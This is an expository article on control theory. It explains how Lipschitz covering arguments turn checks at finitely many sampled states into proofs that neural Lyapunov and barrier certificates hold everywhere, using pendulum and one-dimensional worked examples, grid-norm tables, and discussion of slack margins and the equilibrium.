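# Lipschitz covering arguments: how checks at finitely many states can prove a safety certificate at every state

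## Certificates and what a finite check leaves open

A Lipschitz covering argument proves that an inequality holds at every point of a region from a check at finitely many points. Control engineers apply it to certificates, which are functions used to prove that a controlled machine, such as a drone or a walking robot, is stable or stays out of danger. A certificate proves this only if its inequalities hold at every state the machine might be in. There are infinitely many such states, but a computer can check only finitely many. The covering argument extends the result to the unchecked states by using a bound on how fast the quantity in the inequality can change between neighbouring states.

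Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, trace the theory of certificates back more than a century. For most of that time engineers had to build certificates by hand, one system at a time. Since about 2018 robotics researchers have trained neural networks to serve as certificates, but training gives evidence about the states it used without proving anything about the others.

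### The closed loop and its certificates

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the control input, determines what happens next. For a pendulum on a motor the list has two entries, the angle θ from the upright position and the angular velocity ω. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses a pendulum of 1 kg on a 1 m rod, with θ between −π and π, ω between −3 and 3 radians per second, and a motor torque u between −15 and 15. Without the friction and outside disturbance that the paper adds, gravity contributes 9.81 sin θ to the angular acceleration and the motor contributes u. Over a time step of a hundredth of a second this gives, approximately,

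θ⁺ = θ + 0.01 ω,  ω⁺ = ω + 0.01 (9.81 sin θ + u(θ, ω)),

where the plus sign marks the value one step later and u(θ, ω) is the torque that the controller applies in that state. The controller may itself be a neural network: *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) describes one that swings a simulated pendulum up and holds it there. With a fixed controller the next state depends on the present state alone, so the whole arrangement has the form x⁺ = f(x). Dynamics and controller together make up the closed-loop system. For the moment f is known exactly and contains no randomness.

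Showing directly that the pendulum ends up upright would require following every trajectory from every starting state forever. A certificate replaces this condition on trajectories with a condition on individual states, which Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe as its appeal in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*.

For stability the certificate is a Lyapunov function. Let 0 be an equilibrium, a state that f maps to itself, and let X be a bounded set of states around it. A continuous function V is a Lyapunov function on X if

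V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0 at every other state x of X.

Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) state the theorem in this one-step form in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*. Every step lowers V, so a trajectory that starts in a level set {x : V(x) ≤ c} contained in X never leaves the level set. The state must also approach the equilibrium, because V cannot fall below zero and each step lowers V by at least some fixed positive amount while the state stays at least a given distance from the equilibrium. For example, if x⁺ = x/2 and V(x) = x², then V(f(x)) − V(x) = −¾x², which is negative everywhere except at 0. In continuous time, the derivative of V along the trajectory replaces the difference.

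For safety the certificate is a barrier function. Some states are unsafe (the pendulum has fallen, the drone has hit a wall) and the system starts somewhere in a given set of initial states. A discrete-time barrier function B satisfies

B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state,
B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state,
B(f(x)) ≤ λB(x) at every state with B(x) ≤ 0,

for some fixed λ between 0 and 1. If B is at most zero now, the last inequality keeps it at most zero one step later, and therefore, by induction, forever. Unsafe states all have B > 0, so the trajectory never reaches one. For x⁺ = x/2 with every state beyond ±1 unsafe, B(x) = x² − 1 and λ = ½ will do, since B(f(x)) − λB(x) comes to −¼x² − ½. Wang and colleagues use the opposite sign, with the safe states where the function is at least zero, and they allow any strictly increasing function that vanishes at zero in place of multiplication by λ. The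 set where B ≤ 0 must also lie inside X, or a step could carry the system to a place where nobody has checked anything.

A barrier certificate proves that a system is safe, but Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that failing to find one for a nonlinear system does not show whether the system is safe.

These conditions have a common shape. Move everything to one side and each becomes a condition function q that must satisfy q(x) ≤ 0, or q(x) < 0 where the inequality is strict, on some bounded domain:

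| Condition | q(x) | Where it must hold |
|---|---|---|
| V is positive | −V(x), strict | X without the equilibrium |
| V decreases | V(f(x)) − V(x), strict | X without the equilibrium |
| Initial states lie inside | B(x) | initial states |
| Unsafe states lie outside | −B(x), strict | unsafe states in X |
| The inside keeps its trajectories | B(f(x)) − λB(x) | states with B(x) ≤ 0 |

From here on, X stands for whichever of these sets the condition applies to. Checking a certificate then means establishing the sign of q on X, and the details of the system, whether a pendulum or a drone, enter only through q.

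### Training on samples

To train a neural certificate, one draws a large number N of states x₁, …, x_N from X and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss

(1/N) · [max(q(x₁), 0) + … + max(q(x_N), 0)].

Each sampled state that violates the condition adds the size of its violation to the training loss, and a state that satisfies it adds nothing. If a certificate has several conditions, the loss has one such sum for each, with weights that the designer tunes. Dawson and colleagues train a Lyapunov function for the inverted pendulum this way, using a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units and 10,000 states drawn uniformly. In their plot, V falls to zero along the controlled trajectories. They also train a barrier function on 100,000 states for a satellite that must keep its distance from another, which is a system with six state variables.

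In the plane, 10,000 training points amount to a grid of 100 by 100, and in six dimensions, 100,000 points amount to fewer than seven along each axis. Most of the state space lies some way from any training point, and the loss contains no term for those states. Dawson and colleagues therefore warn that zero loss is only statistical evidence that a certificate is valid.

Trained certificates sometimes fail between their samples. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026), which concerns a relaxed kind of barrier function that may rise for a few steps, shows a candidate whose level sets cut into the initial and unsafe regions they were supposed to separate. Searching for violations helps, but the usual method can miss some. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) describe this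 method, in which an optimiser starts from some states and climbs towards larger violations. It explores only a narrow neighbourhood, so it can find nothing while unsafe states remain elsewhere. An exact verifier then finds the violation that the search missed, the network is retrained, and the cycle can repeat many times.

### A million good samples and a bad state between two of them

For example, suppose the state is a single variable between 0 and 1, and we check q at a million evenly spaced states, 0.000001, 0.000002 and so on up to 1. Suppose also that q equals −0.1 everywhere except between 0.500000 and 0.500001, where it rises in a straight line to +0.1 at the midpoint and falls in a straight line back to −0.1. Every sample satisfies the condition with a margin of 0.1, but the condition is false on the middle half of that gap.

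Three rectified linear units, the standard building block that computes max(0, ·), are enough to produce such a tent if their weights are large. Since q contains f, a controller that changes its torque abruptly between two neighbouring states can also produce a spike, even when the certificate is smooth.

Random sampling does not reliably find it either. The violating strip takes up one two-millionth of the domain, so a million independent uniform draws all miss it with probability (1 − 0.0000005)^1,000,000, or about 61 per cent. For the pendulum, a million samples form a 1,000 by 1,000 grid with neighbouring angles about a third of a degree apart, and a violating patch can fit between four neighbouring grid points. If the patch violates the barrier condition strongly enough, B turns positive one step after a trajectory enters the patch. The induction fails at that step, so the proof does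 not hold for any trajectory that passes through the patch.

### Few violations, or none

There are two ways to respond to the gap, and they promise different things.

The statistical response accepts that some violating states may exist and bounds the probability r that a randomly drawn state is one of them. The probability that N independent draws all pass is (1 − r)^N, so if they do all pass, either r is small or the draws were lucky. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) uses the same formula for simulators that a language model writes as code. It points out that when a verifier finds no counterexample, none exists, whereas a sampler that finds none shows only that none appeared in N draws.

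With numbers: if r were 0.000014 or more, a million draws would all pass with probability below one in a million. So after a million clean draws one may claim, with confidence 99.9999 per cent, that fewer than 14 states in a million violate the condition. The confidence refers to the draw of the samples and r to the states, and the two should not run together. The draws must also be fresh, because a network trained until its loss vanished on certain states will of course pass on those states. (Scenario programs, a statistical method that chooses the certificate and bounds its violations from the same samples, need a more careful count.)

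Fourteen in a million is small enough for many purposes, but it measures a share of X under the sampling distribution, and the closed-loop system does not visit states according to that distribution. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) observes that the states on an infinite run occupy a negligible volume compared with the whole domain, and Wang and colleagues note that under a stabilising controller the recorded states cluster around the equilibria. Almost every run could therefore pass through a tiny violating patch near the upright position, while a much larger patch in a remote corner might never matter. Wang and colleagues present a scheme that samples whole trajectories instead. It draws initial states, simulates each for a fixed time and bounds the share of starts that end in failure. This accounts for where the system goes, at least up to the time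 limit, but still allows a share of failing starts. Samari and colleagues' main complaint about statistical guarantees in safety-critical work is that they cannot exclude rare but critical violations, even when the system is deterministic, and that pushing the tolerated share to zero takes infinitely many samples.

The Lipschitz response rules out violations entirely, but it requires a bound on how fast q can change between samples. To climb from −0.1 to +0.1 within half a gap, as the tent does, q needs a slope of 400,000. Even touching zero at the midpoint takes a slope of 200,000. If we know for certain that q never changes faster than 100,000 per unit, we can rule out the tent and every other violation without drawing another sample.

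Three definitions make this precise for states with several entries. A norm ‖x‖ measures the length of a vector: for (3, 4) the Euclidean norm is 5, and the maximum norm, which takes the largest entry, is 4. A ball of radius ε around x is the set of all states within distance ε of x; in the plane it is a disc under the Euclidean norm and a square under the maximum norm. A Lipschitz constant of q on X is a number L such that

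|q(x) − q(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in X.

In the barrier example above, q(x) = −¼x² − ½ has L = ½ on the interval from −1 to 1. It has no Lipschitz constant on the whole real line, because its steepness grows without bound, which is one reason to keep X bounded.

Given such an L, if balls around the samples cover X and the condition holds at each sample with enough margin, then it holds at every state. Richards and colleagues used a test of this kind for their Lyapunov networks in 2018. Samari and colleagues stress that, for a system without randomness and samples on a grid, the guarantee has neither a violation probability nor a confidence level attached. It does depend on the assumption about L. Dawson and colleagues note that the constant can be hard to estimate, that a safe overestimate can be very loose, and that the number of grid points becomes prohibitive as state variables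 are added. If L is too small, a false certificate may pass the check.

A verification method is *sound* if it never declares a false certificate valid. Testing q at a million states and accepting the certificate if all pass is not sound, as the tent example shows. The covering argument is sound whenever L is a Lipschitz constant of q. Exact solvers are also sound. They use explicit formulas for the network and the dynamics to search for a state that violates the condition, and Dawson and colleagues report that the computation required typically grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A covering check doesn't need the formulas, only L and the values of q at the samples.

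A sound method can fail to recognise a true certificate, and the covering argument does so even in the simplest example here. V(x) = x² is a valid Lyapunov function for x⁺ = x/2, but its condition function −¾x² approaches zero at the equilibrium, so no finite set of samples leaves enough margin to prove the decrease arbitrarily close to the equilibrium.

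## The covering argument, step by step

Let q be a condition function on a closed and bounded domain X, and let x₁, …, x_N be states of X at which a computer has evaluated it. Suppose that for some numbers L and ε:

1. Slack: q(xᵢ) ≤ −Lε at every sample xᵢ.
2. Lipschitz constant: |q(x) − q(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in X.
3. Cover: every state of X lies within distance ε of some sample, so the samples form an ε-net of X.

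Then q(x) ≤ 0 at every state x of X.

For the proof, take any x in X. By the cover premise some sample xᵢ satisfies ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε, and the other two premises give

q(x) ≤ q(xᵢ) + L‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ −Lε + Lε = 0.

If the samples satisfy the strict inequality q(xᵢ) < −Lε, the same argument gives q(x) < 0, which is the form a Lyapunov function needs.

The proof does not depend on where the samples came from, so the training states can be used if they cover X. The proof also holds if L is larger than the smallest Lipschitz constant. The only effect is that the condition needs more slack at the samples.

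Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, proved a version of the covering argument for the Lyapunov decrease condition. They check V(f(x)) < V(x) − Lτ at grid points, where τ corresponds to ε. They know f only through a statistical model, so their conclusion holds with high probability. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, treat the barrier condition B(f(x)) ≤ λB(x). If every sample satisfies it with slack δ, the samples can be as far apart as ε = δ/L allows, where L is built from Lipschitz constants of B and f.

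Samari and colleagues state the general form in the reverse order. They fix the samples first, then test whether μ* + Lϱ ≤ 0, where μ* is the largest sampled value of q and ϱ is the covering radius. Their optimiser chooses the certificate's coefficients to make μ* as small as possible before this test, so it can return a certificate that satisfies the condition at every sample but fails the test.

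### Grids and norms

The simplest ε-net is a grid, which divides X into cubes of side d, called cells, with a sample at the centre of each. The states in a cell farthest from its sample are the corners, which differ from the centre by d/2 along each of the n axes. Their distance from the sample is d/2 in the maximum norm, √n·d/2 in the Euclidean norm, and n·d/2 in the 1-norm, which adds up the absolute values of the entries. Setting this distance equal to ε gives the largest spacing d that still covers the domain. The last column applies this rule to the pendulum, whose domain measures 2π by 6.

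| Norm | Centre to corner | Spacing d | Pendulum samples at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | d/2 | 2ε | 315 × 300 = 94,500 |
| Euclidean | (d/2)√n | 2ε/√n | 445 × 425 = 189,125 |
| 1-norm | (d/2)n | 2ε/n | 629 × 600 = 377,400 |

The number of samples is the product of the domain's side lengths, each divided by d and rounded up. Mulagaleti and Del Prete give this count for the Euclidean spacing. *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous, Inelastic, Frictional Impacts* (2021), a paper on colliding bodies, uses the same geometry, with M points per axis in an n-dimensional cube of side h forming a Euclidean net of radius h√n/(2M).

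In the table, the maximum norm needs a quarter as many checks as the 1-norm in the plane for the same ε, but L also depends on the norm. For a linear function q(x) = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b, the smallest Lipschitz constant is |a₁| + … + |aₙ| in the maximum norm, the Euclidean length of (a₁, …, aₙ) in the Euclidean norm, and the largest |aₖ| in the 1-norm. On a grid in the plane with spacing d, the required slack Lε for q = x₁ + x₂ is d in all three norms. For q = x₁ it is d/2 in the maximum norm, about 0.71d in the Euclidean norm and d in the 1-norm, while the actual rise in q from the centre of a cell to its edge is d/2. On a grid of cubes, the maximum norm never requires more slack than the other two, provided L is computed directly in that norm. Multiplying a Euclidean constant by √n also gives a valid constant for the maximum norm, but Lε is then the same as in the Euclidean norm.

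The covering radius ε and the Lipschitz constant L must come from the same norm. For example, let X be the square of side 0.2 centred at the origin, with a single sample at its centre, and let q(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 0.15. The sample covers X with ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm, and q has Lipschitz constant L = √2 ≈ 1.414 in the Euclidean norm. Multiplying these gives a slack of about 0.141. Since q is −0.15 at the centre, the check appears to prove that q is negative on all of X, but q is +0.05 at the corner (0.1, 0.1). Using the same norm for both gives a slack of 0.2, either as 2 × 0.1 in the maximum norm or as 1.414 × 0.1414 in the Euclidean norm, and the check correctly fails.

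*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses cubic cells with 1-norm Lipschitz constants. Each cell's half-width is the intended 1-norm distance divided by the number of state variables, so even the corners lie within that distance of the center.

### A worked example

Consider a system with one state variable,

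x⁺ = 0.6x + 0.2 sin x,

and the candidate V(x) = x². The condition function for the decrease of V is

q(x) = (0.6x + 0.2 sin x)² − x².

We check it on 0.2 ≤ |x| ≤ 1, leaving out the states around the equilibrium, where q tends to zero. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021), which treats systems with random disturbances, also removes a set from the state space before building its mesh.

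This system is simple enough that we can find the largest value of q in advance. Since q falls as |x| grows, its largest value on the domain is at |x| = 0.2. There the next state has absolute value 0.15973, so q = 0.02551 − 0.04, or about −0.0145.

A rough bound on L is enough. On the interval from −1 to 1, the slope of V is at most 2 in absolute value, and the slope of f, which is 0.6 + 0.2 cos x, is at most 0.8. So V(f(x)) changes at a rate of at most 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and V(x) at a rate of at most 2. Adding these rates gives L = 3.6, and dividing 0.0145 by 3.6 gives ε ≈ 0.0040.

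The domain consists of two intervals of length 0.8. Dividing each into 100 cells of width 0.008, with one sample at the center of each cell, gives 200 samples. The required slack is 3.6 × 0.004 = 0.0144. At the samples nearest the excluded interval, ±0.204, q is −0.0151. It is −0.0933 at ±0.5 and −0.4061 at the outermost samples, ±0.996. Every sample passes, so V decreases at every state with 0.2 ≤ |x| ≤ 1, including those between samples.

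The smallest valid L is about 0.912, the steepness of q at |x| = 1. With that constant, ε could be 0.0159, and 52 cells, 26 on each side, would be enough. The rough bound needs almost four times as many samples because it adds 1.6 and 2, as if the changes in the two terms of q reinforced each other. But V(f(x)) and V(x) rise together, so most of the change in one cancels against the change in the other.

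### What a failed check means

With half as many cells, each cell is 0.016 wide, ε is 0.008, and the required slack rises to 0.0288. At x = 0.208, q is −0.0157, so the condition holds at this state. The calculation above shows that it also holds throughout the cell, but the sample does not have enough slack to prove it. The same happens at 0.224, 0.240, 0.256 and 0.272, and at the five mirror-image samples on the negative side.

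A sample in X can therefore come out in any of these ways:

| Value at the sample | What follows |
|---|---|
| q(xᵢ) ≤ −Lε | The condition holds at every state of X within ε of xᵢ |
| −Lε < q(xᵢ) ≤ 0 | Undecided: it holds at xᵢ, and may or may not hold nearby |
| q(xᵢ) > 0 | The condition is false at xᵢ |

For a strict condition, q(xᵢ) = 0 is already a violation, and a sample must lie strictly below −Lε to clear its neighbourhood.

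Results from the other samples still hold when some samples are undecided. In the example, the other 90 samples prove that V decreases for 0.28 ≤ |x| ≤ 1, but leave open whether it decreases for |x| between 0.2 and 0.28.

Badings and colleagues build the distinction into their training loop. They call a sample a hard violation if it already disproves the certificate. If there are no hard violations, the verifier refines the grid around the samples that failed. Otherwise, it returns all the failed samples to the training procedure as counterexamples. Mulagaleti and Del Prete use a simpler rule. Their certifier reports failure as soon as any sample misses the required slack, and they suggest adding that sample to the training set before training again. This makes sense as a way to improve the candidate, since they train for the slack as well as for the condition, but a reported failure does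 not show that the barrier function was invalid.

Whether a finer grid would settle an undecided sample depends on the largest value that q takes anywhere on X. Call it m. (A continuous function on a closed and bounded set attains its largest value.)

Suppose m = −δ for some δ > 0. Then every sample on any grid satisfies q(xᵢ) ≤ −δ, which is at most −Lε when ε ≤ δ/L, so a fine enough grid always succeeds. This also holds if L is an overestimate, but the grid then has to be finer than necessary. Berkenkamp and colleagues make the corresponding point about their own test, where a smaller τ improves accuracy but requires more computation.

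If instead m > 0, there is a state x* with q(x*) = m, and the sample xᵢ nearest to it satisfies q(xᵢ) ≥ m − Lε. When ε is smaller than m/L, q(xᵢ) is positive, so xᵢ is a real counterexample.

A procedure that halves the cells after every undecided round will therefore stop with a correct proof or counterexample unless m is exactly zero. In the worked example, starting from one cell per side, it would stop after seven halvings with 128 cells per side. The number of cells is finite for any δ > 0, but the argument doesn't guarantee that there are few enough to check in practice.

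When m = 0, the condition q ≤ 0 holds, but q is at least −Lε at the sample nearest to the state where q is zero. That sample can pass the check only if q decreases at the full rate L all the way from that state to the sample. If L is an overestimate, the sample can never pass.

### Edges and escaping trajectories

The cover premise must hold for every state of X, and it is easiest to get wrong at the edge. The million samples of the earlier example run from 0.000001 to 1. A state between two neighbouring samples lies within 0.0000005 of one of them, but the state 0 is 0.000001 from the nearest sample. The covering radius is therefore twice what the gaps between samples suggest. With slack 0.1 at every sample and L = 150,000, q cannot become positive between two samples, but it could reach +0.05 at 0. Moving every sample half a gap to the left puts the samples at the centres of the cells and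 removes the problem.

For curved sets there is no such shift. A level set {x : V(x) ≤ c} generally cuts through the cells of a grid, so a state just inside it can have its nearest grid point just outside. The theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues, as worded, requires the check only at grid points inside the level set, so a state near the edge may be farther than τ from the nearest checked point. Even in one dimension the distance can approach 2τ, and the bound then allows q to rise almost to +Lτ. Mulagaleti and Del Prete's theorem correctly requires a net made of points inside the set, but they propose to build it by covering a larger box and discarding the points that fall outside the set, which can leave states next to the edge uncovered.

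Badings and colleagues avoid this by checking every cell that touches the relevant set, including cells whose centre lies outside it. This works if L is also valid between the set and those outside centres. A positive value of q at such a centre is not a counterexample, because the condition need not hold there. One can instead sample a state of X within the cell. In the maximum norm, that sample can be a full cell width from other states in the cell, rather than at most half a width, so it needs twice the slack.

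Sometimes the certificate itself defines the set, as with the barrier condition at states where B(x) ≤ 0. A cell whose centre xᵢ has B(xᵢ) > 0 may still contain such states, so deciding which cells touch the set also requires a bound. If L_B is a Lipschitz constant of B, we can safely skip a cell only when B(xᵢ) > L_B ε. Badings and colleagues apply the same principle with a lower bound on the certificate over the whole cell.

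A complete cover proves only that the inequality holds on X. Stability or safety also requires that trajectories stay where it holds. Let X be the rectangle |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 3, and let V(x) = x₁² + x₂². A step from (0, 3) to (2, 0) lowers V from 9 to 4, so it satisfies the decrease condition, but it takes the system out of X, where the certificate no longer applies. Richards and colleagues therefore accept only level sets that lie inside the region where V decreases. In the rectangle, the largest such set is the disc of radius 1, about a quarter of the area checked. Berkenkamp and colleagues handle part of the requirement by defining their system so that its dynamics map X into itself.

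In the one-dimensional example, the level set V ≤ 1 is the interval from −1 to 1. A state with 0.2 ≤ |x| ≤ 1 moves to a state with smaller V, so it stays in the interval. The 200 samples give no information about where a state with |x| < 0.2 moves next, so those states need a separate argument. Here the formula for f gives |x⁺| ≤ 0.8|x|, which puts the next state within 0.16 of the origin. Together, the two parts show that every trajectory that starts between −1 and 1 enters the interval |x| < 0.2 and remains there.

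The value L = 3.6 depends on the same fact, because q uses V at both the current and next states, and the slope of V is at most 2 only between −1 and 1. If a single step could carry the system from X to x = 5, where the slope of V is 10, then 3.6 might no longer be a Lipschitz constant of q, and the check could pass at every sample even though the certificate is false.

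## The slack that every sampled condition must have

The worked example used a grid chosen to fit the slack that V = x² already had. When training a certificate, the designer has to require slack, because the training loss described earlier is zero even when q(xᵢ) = 0 at every sample. Such a certificate satisfies the condition at each sample but may violate it at nearby states.

### Asking for slack

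The usual way to get this slack is to add a margin δ to the loss, replacing max(q(xᵢ), 0) with max(q(xᵢ) + δ, 0). The loss then reaches zero only when q(xᵢ) ≤ −δ at every training state. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) uses margins of 0.001 on the initial and unsafe sets to train a barrier function for a benchmark problem.

In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) used a grid of 256 by 256 states to train a controller and a barrier function together for a car that moves at constant speed and has to follow a straight path. An exact solver could not verify the result with zero margins, but it succeeded after Zhao and colleagues raised the margin on the barrier's derivative to 0.01 and continued training. Their solver does not use a covering argument, but it approximates parts of the network and needs slack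 to absorb the approximation error. They recommend starting with zero margins and raising them gradually, because training is faster with small margins.

Samari and colleagues instead make μ, the largest sampled value of q, as small as possible before checking whether μ + Lε ≤ 0. In the worked example, μ is −0.0151 and Lε is 0.0144, so the sum is −0.0007 and the check passes. If the certificate is linear in its parameters, as a polynomial is in its coefficients, then q is too, and the minimisation is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. The parameters need limits, however. For V(x) = px² with p unrestricted, the program has no solution because every increase in p lowers μ.

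### Only the ratio of slack to steepness counts

If the condition holds with slack δ at every sample, the samples are enough for a proof when ε ≤ δ/L. The ratio δ/L is the radius around a sample within which the condition is certain to hold.

Multiplying V by 10 multiplies q by 10 at every state. In the worked example, the slack at |x| = 0.2 grows from 0.0145 to 0.145, L grows from 3.6 to 36, and their ratio stays at 0.0040. The same holds for every condition on a Lyapunov or barrier function in the table at the start, since each is linear in the certificate. Enlarging the weights of a network's last layer can therefore meet any margin without making the certificate easier to prove. The margin helps only if something also limits L, which changes with the weights during training.

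Zhao and colleagues found that larger margins did not always help their solver. In continuous time, the rate at which B changes along a trajectory is ‖∇B‖ · ‖velocity‖ · cos θ, where ∇B is the gradient of B and θ is the angle between the gradient and the velocity. If the velocity is large, this product can satisfy a large margin even when θ is barely above 90 degrees, and a small error in the gradient can then reverse its sign. They added a loss term that divides the product by both lengths, leaving only cos θ, which does not change when B is rescaled.

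A different certificate for the same system can have a larger ratio. V(x) = |x| has the same level sets as x² and proves the same thing. Its condition function is q(x) = |0.6x + 0.2 sin x| − |x|, which is −0.0403 at |x| = 0.2. Adding the steepest slopes of the two terms, as before, gives L = 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. The ratio is 0.0403/1.8 = 0.022, compared with 0.0040 for x², so 36 samples are enough instead of 200.

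### Where the slack has to vanish

The worked example left out the states around the equilibrium because q tends to zero there. This limit is the same for every certificate, controller and training method, since V(f(0)) − V(0) = 0 for every V.

In the worked example the next state is about 0.8x when x is small, so q ≈ 0.64x² − x² = −0.36x². If we exclude the states with |x| < r, the smallest slack on the rest is about 0.36r². With L = 3.6 this gives ε = r²/10, and a uniform grid needs 10(1 − r)/r² cells. For V = |x| the slack shrinks in proportion to r instead of r².

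| Excluded radius r | Cells for V = x² | Cells for V = \|x\| |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 36 |
| 0.02 | 24,500 | 442 |
| 0.002 | 2,495,000 | 4,492 |

A quadratic V makes this worse. In a system with two state variables, such as the pendulum, reducing the radius tenfold makes ε a hundred times smaller and the grid about 10,000 times larger. Much of this growth comes from using one ε everywhere. Mulagaleti and Del Prete build a separate net for each band of the certificate's values, and other methods refine the grid only where needed. These methods need fewer points, but they still cannot extend the check all the way to the equilibrium.

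Exact solvers also have trouble at the equilibrium. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) explains that both sides of the inequality vanish there, so solvers report states arbitrarily close to it as possible counterexamples. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) removes a very small region around the origin when it uses dReal, an interval-based solver, and describes this as common practice. If nobody examines the removed region, the proof shows only that trajectories come close to the equilibrium. To show that they converge to it, one has to prove the inner region stable by another method.

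The standard route is linearisation. Near the equilibrium the dynamics are a linear part Ax plus a remainder g(x) that shrinks faster than x. If the linear system is stable, it has a quadratic Lyapunov function V_P(x) = xᵀPx, and one then shows that the remainder is too small to spoil the decrease. *LyZNet* (2024), a software tool for continuous-time systems, picks a positive definite matrix Q and solves PA + AᵀP = −Q for P. V_P then decreases wherever

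2xᵀPg(x) ≤ r‖x‖²

for some r slightly below the smallest eigenvalue of Q (this r is unrelated to the excluded radius). Both sides of this inequality are zero at the origin too, and dReal still returns a false counterexample there. The tool therefore replaces the inequality by a bound on the derivative of g. That derivative is zero at the origin while the bound it has to meet is positive, so the new condition has slack at exactly the point where the old one had none. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) uses the same step, based on the mean value theorem, and so does not need to leave a neighbourhood unverified.

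In the worked example, A = 0.8 and g(x) = 0.2(sin x − x). Inside the excluded interval |x| ≤ 0.2, the slope of g is at most 0.004 in absolute value, so |x⁺| ≤ 0.804|x| and V = x² falls by at least 35 per cent at every step. Outside the interval, each step lowers V by at least 0.0145, so a trajectory that starts with V = 1 enters the interval within 67 steps.

This route makes several assumptions:

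- The equilibrium must be exact. If a neural controller applies a slightly wrong torque in the upright position, the pendulum's equilibrium lies somewhere else, or there is none nearby.
- The closed-loop system must be differentiable at the equilibrium. A controller made of rectified linear units can have a kink there, and then no single matrix A describes the dynamics nearby.
- The linear part must itself be stable, an assumption that *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) makes explicitly. The system x⁺ = x − x³ converges to 0 from every start between −1 and 1, whereas x⁺ = x + x³ moves away from 0, yet both have A = 1.
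- The region that the local argument covers must contain the whole excluded neighbourhood.

The third assumption can be relaxed. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) allows the leading part of the dynamics to have a degree other than one, provided that the rest shrinks faster. It writes each state near the origin as a distance times a direction, so that the powers of the distance factor out, and then uses a solver to check the shell outside that region.

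If engineers know the dynamics only from data, the excluded neighbourhood cannot be arbitrarily small. *Robustly Learning Regions of Attraction from Fixed Data* (2023) points out that close to the equilibrium the data may be consistent with a velocity of zero, and no function V can be proved to decrease at a state where the velocity might be zero.

### Separate margins for separate conditions

*Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives each condition its own margin and its own rule for how dense the samples must be. A control barrier function is a barrier function for a system whose controller is not yet fixed, so at each state some allowed control input must satisfy the inequality. The data are expert demonstrations, which record the states that a safe controller or a person passed through and the input applied at each.

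Their function h has the opposite sign from B, so the certified set is where h ≥ 0. They define a region D as the union of balls of radius ε around the expert states and surround it with a thin layer of states that they label unsafe, which keeps the certified set inside D. The layer has its own samples, with covering radius ε̄. For the dynamics they use the condition function

q(x) = (rate of change of h at x under the input uᵢ) + α(h(x)),

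which must be at least zero. Here uᵢ is the expert's input at the nearby sample xᵢ, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. One input can serve the whole ball around xᵢ because the condition asks only that some input work. With γ_dyn as the slack and L_q(xᵢ) as a Lipschitz constant of q on that ball, the rule ε ≤ δ/L becomes ε ≤ γ_dyn/L_q(xᵢ).

The last column of the table gives the largest Lipschitz constant that each margin allows in their test with two state variables. In that test, ε = 0.01666 and ε̄ = 0.0333, and the margins from top to bottom are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01.

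| Samples | Requirement | Density rule | Largest constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe layer | h(xᵢ) ≤ −γ_unsafe | ε̄ < γ_unsafe/L_h(xᵢ) | 9 |
| Inner expert states | h(xᵢ) ≥ γ_safe | ε ≤ γ_safe/L_h(xᵢ) | 6 |
| All expert states | q(xᵢ) ≥ γ_dyn | ε ≤ γ_dyn/L_q(xᵢ) | 0.6 |

The dynamics condition is by far the tightest. Robey and colleagues advise experts to demonstrate how to move away from the unsafe set, because motion along the gradient of h increases q without making h steeper. Moving this way improves the ratio δ/L, which rescaling h cannot do.

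The test used a function h built from 200 random cosine functions, with weights fitted by convex optimisation. It compared each condition's actual value at each sample, which may exceed the margin, with the local Lipschitz constant times the covering radius. Every condition passed.

This check falls short of a proof because it uses the length of the gradient at the sample as the local Lipschitz constant, and the gradient can be larger elsewhere in the ball. The tent from the first section, made slightly narrower than its gap, would pass this check because its gradient is zero at every sample. A sum of cosines with modest weights is much smoother than the tent, so the error may be small. The paper gives a bound on the second derivative of h that could correct the constant for h, but correcting the constant for q would require a bound on one more derivative.

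The other problem is that the balls of radius ε around the samples leave gaps. The expert's main paths are circles of radius 0.2666, 0.3 and 0.3333, with 80 samples on each. Neighbouring circles are 0.0333 apart, which is twice ε, so a state midway between two circles is within ε of a sample only if it lies directly between two samples. Some midway states are about 0.02 from the nearest sample. If D is the union of the balls, it has small holes there that the check does not cover. The samples may have enough slack for a radius of 0.021, but the reported check uses ε = 0.01666.

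They also trained barrier functions for two aircraft that must avoid each other, a problem with six state variables. One data set came from a controller started at 400 random states and the other from people flying simulated aircraft. The margins, chosen by grid search, were 3.0 for safe states, 0.5 for unsafe states and 0.05 for the dynamics. For every starting position tested, both learned functions kept the aircraft apart in simulation. The paper reports no covering radius or Lipschitz constant for this system, so the simulations are evidence of safety only from those starting positions.

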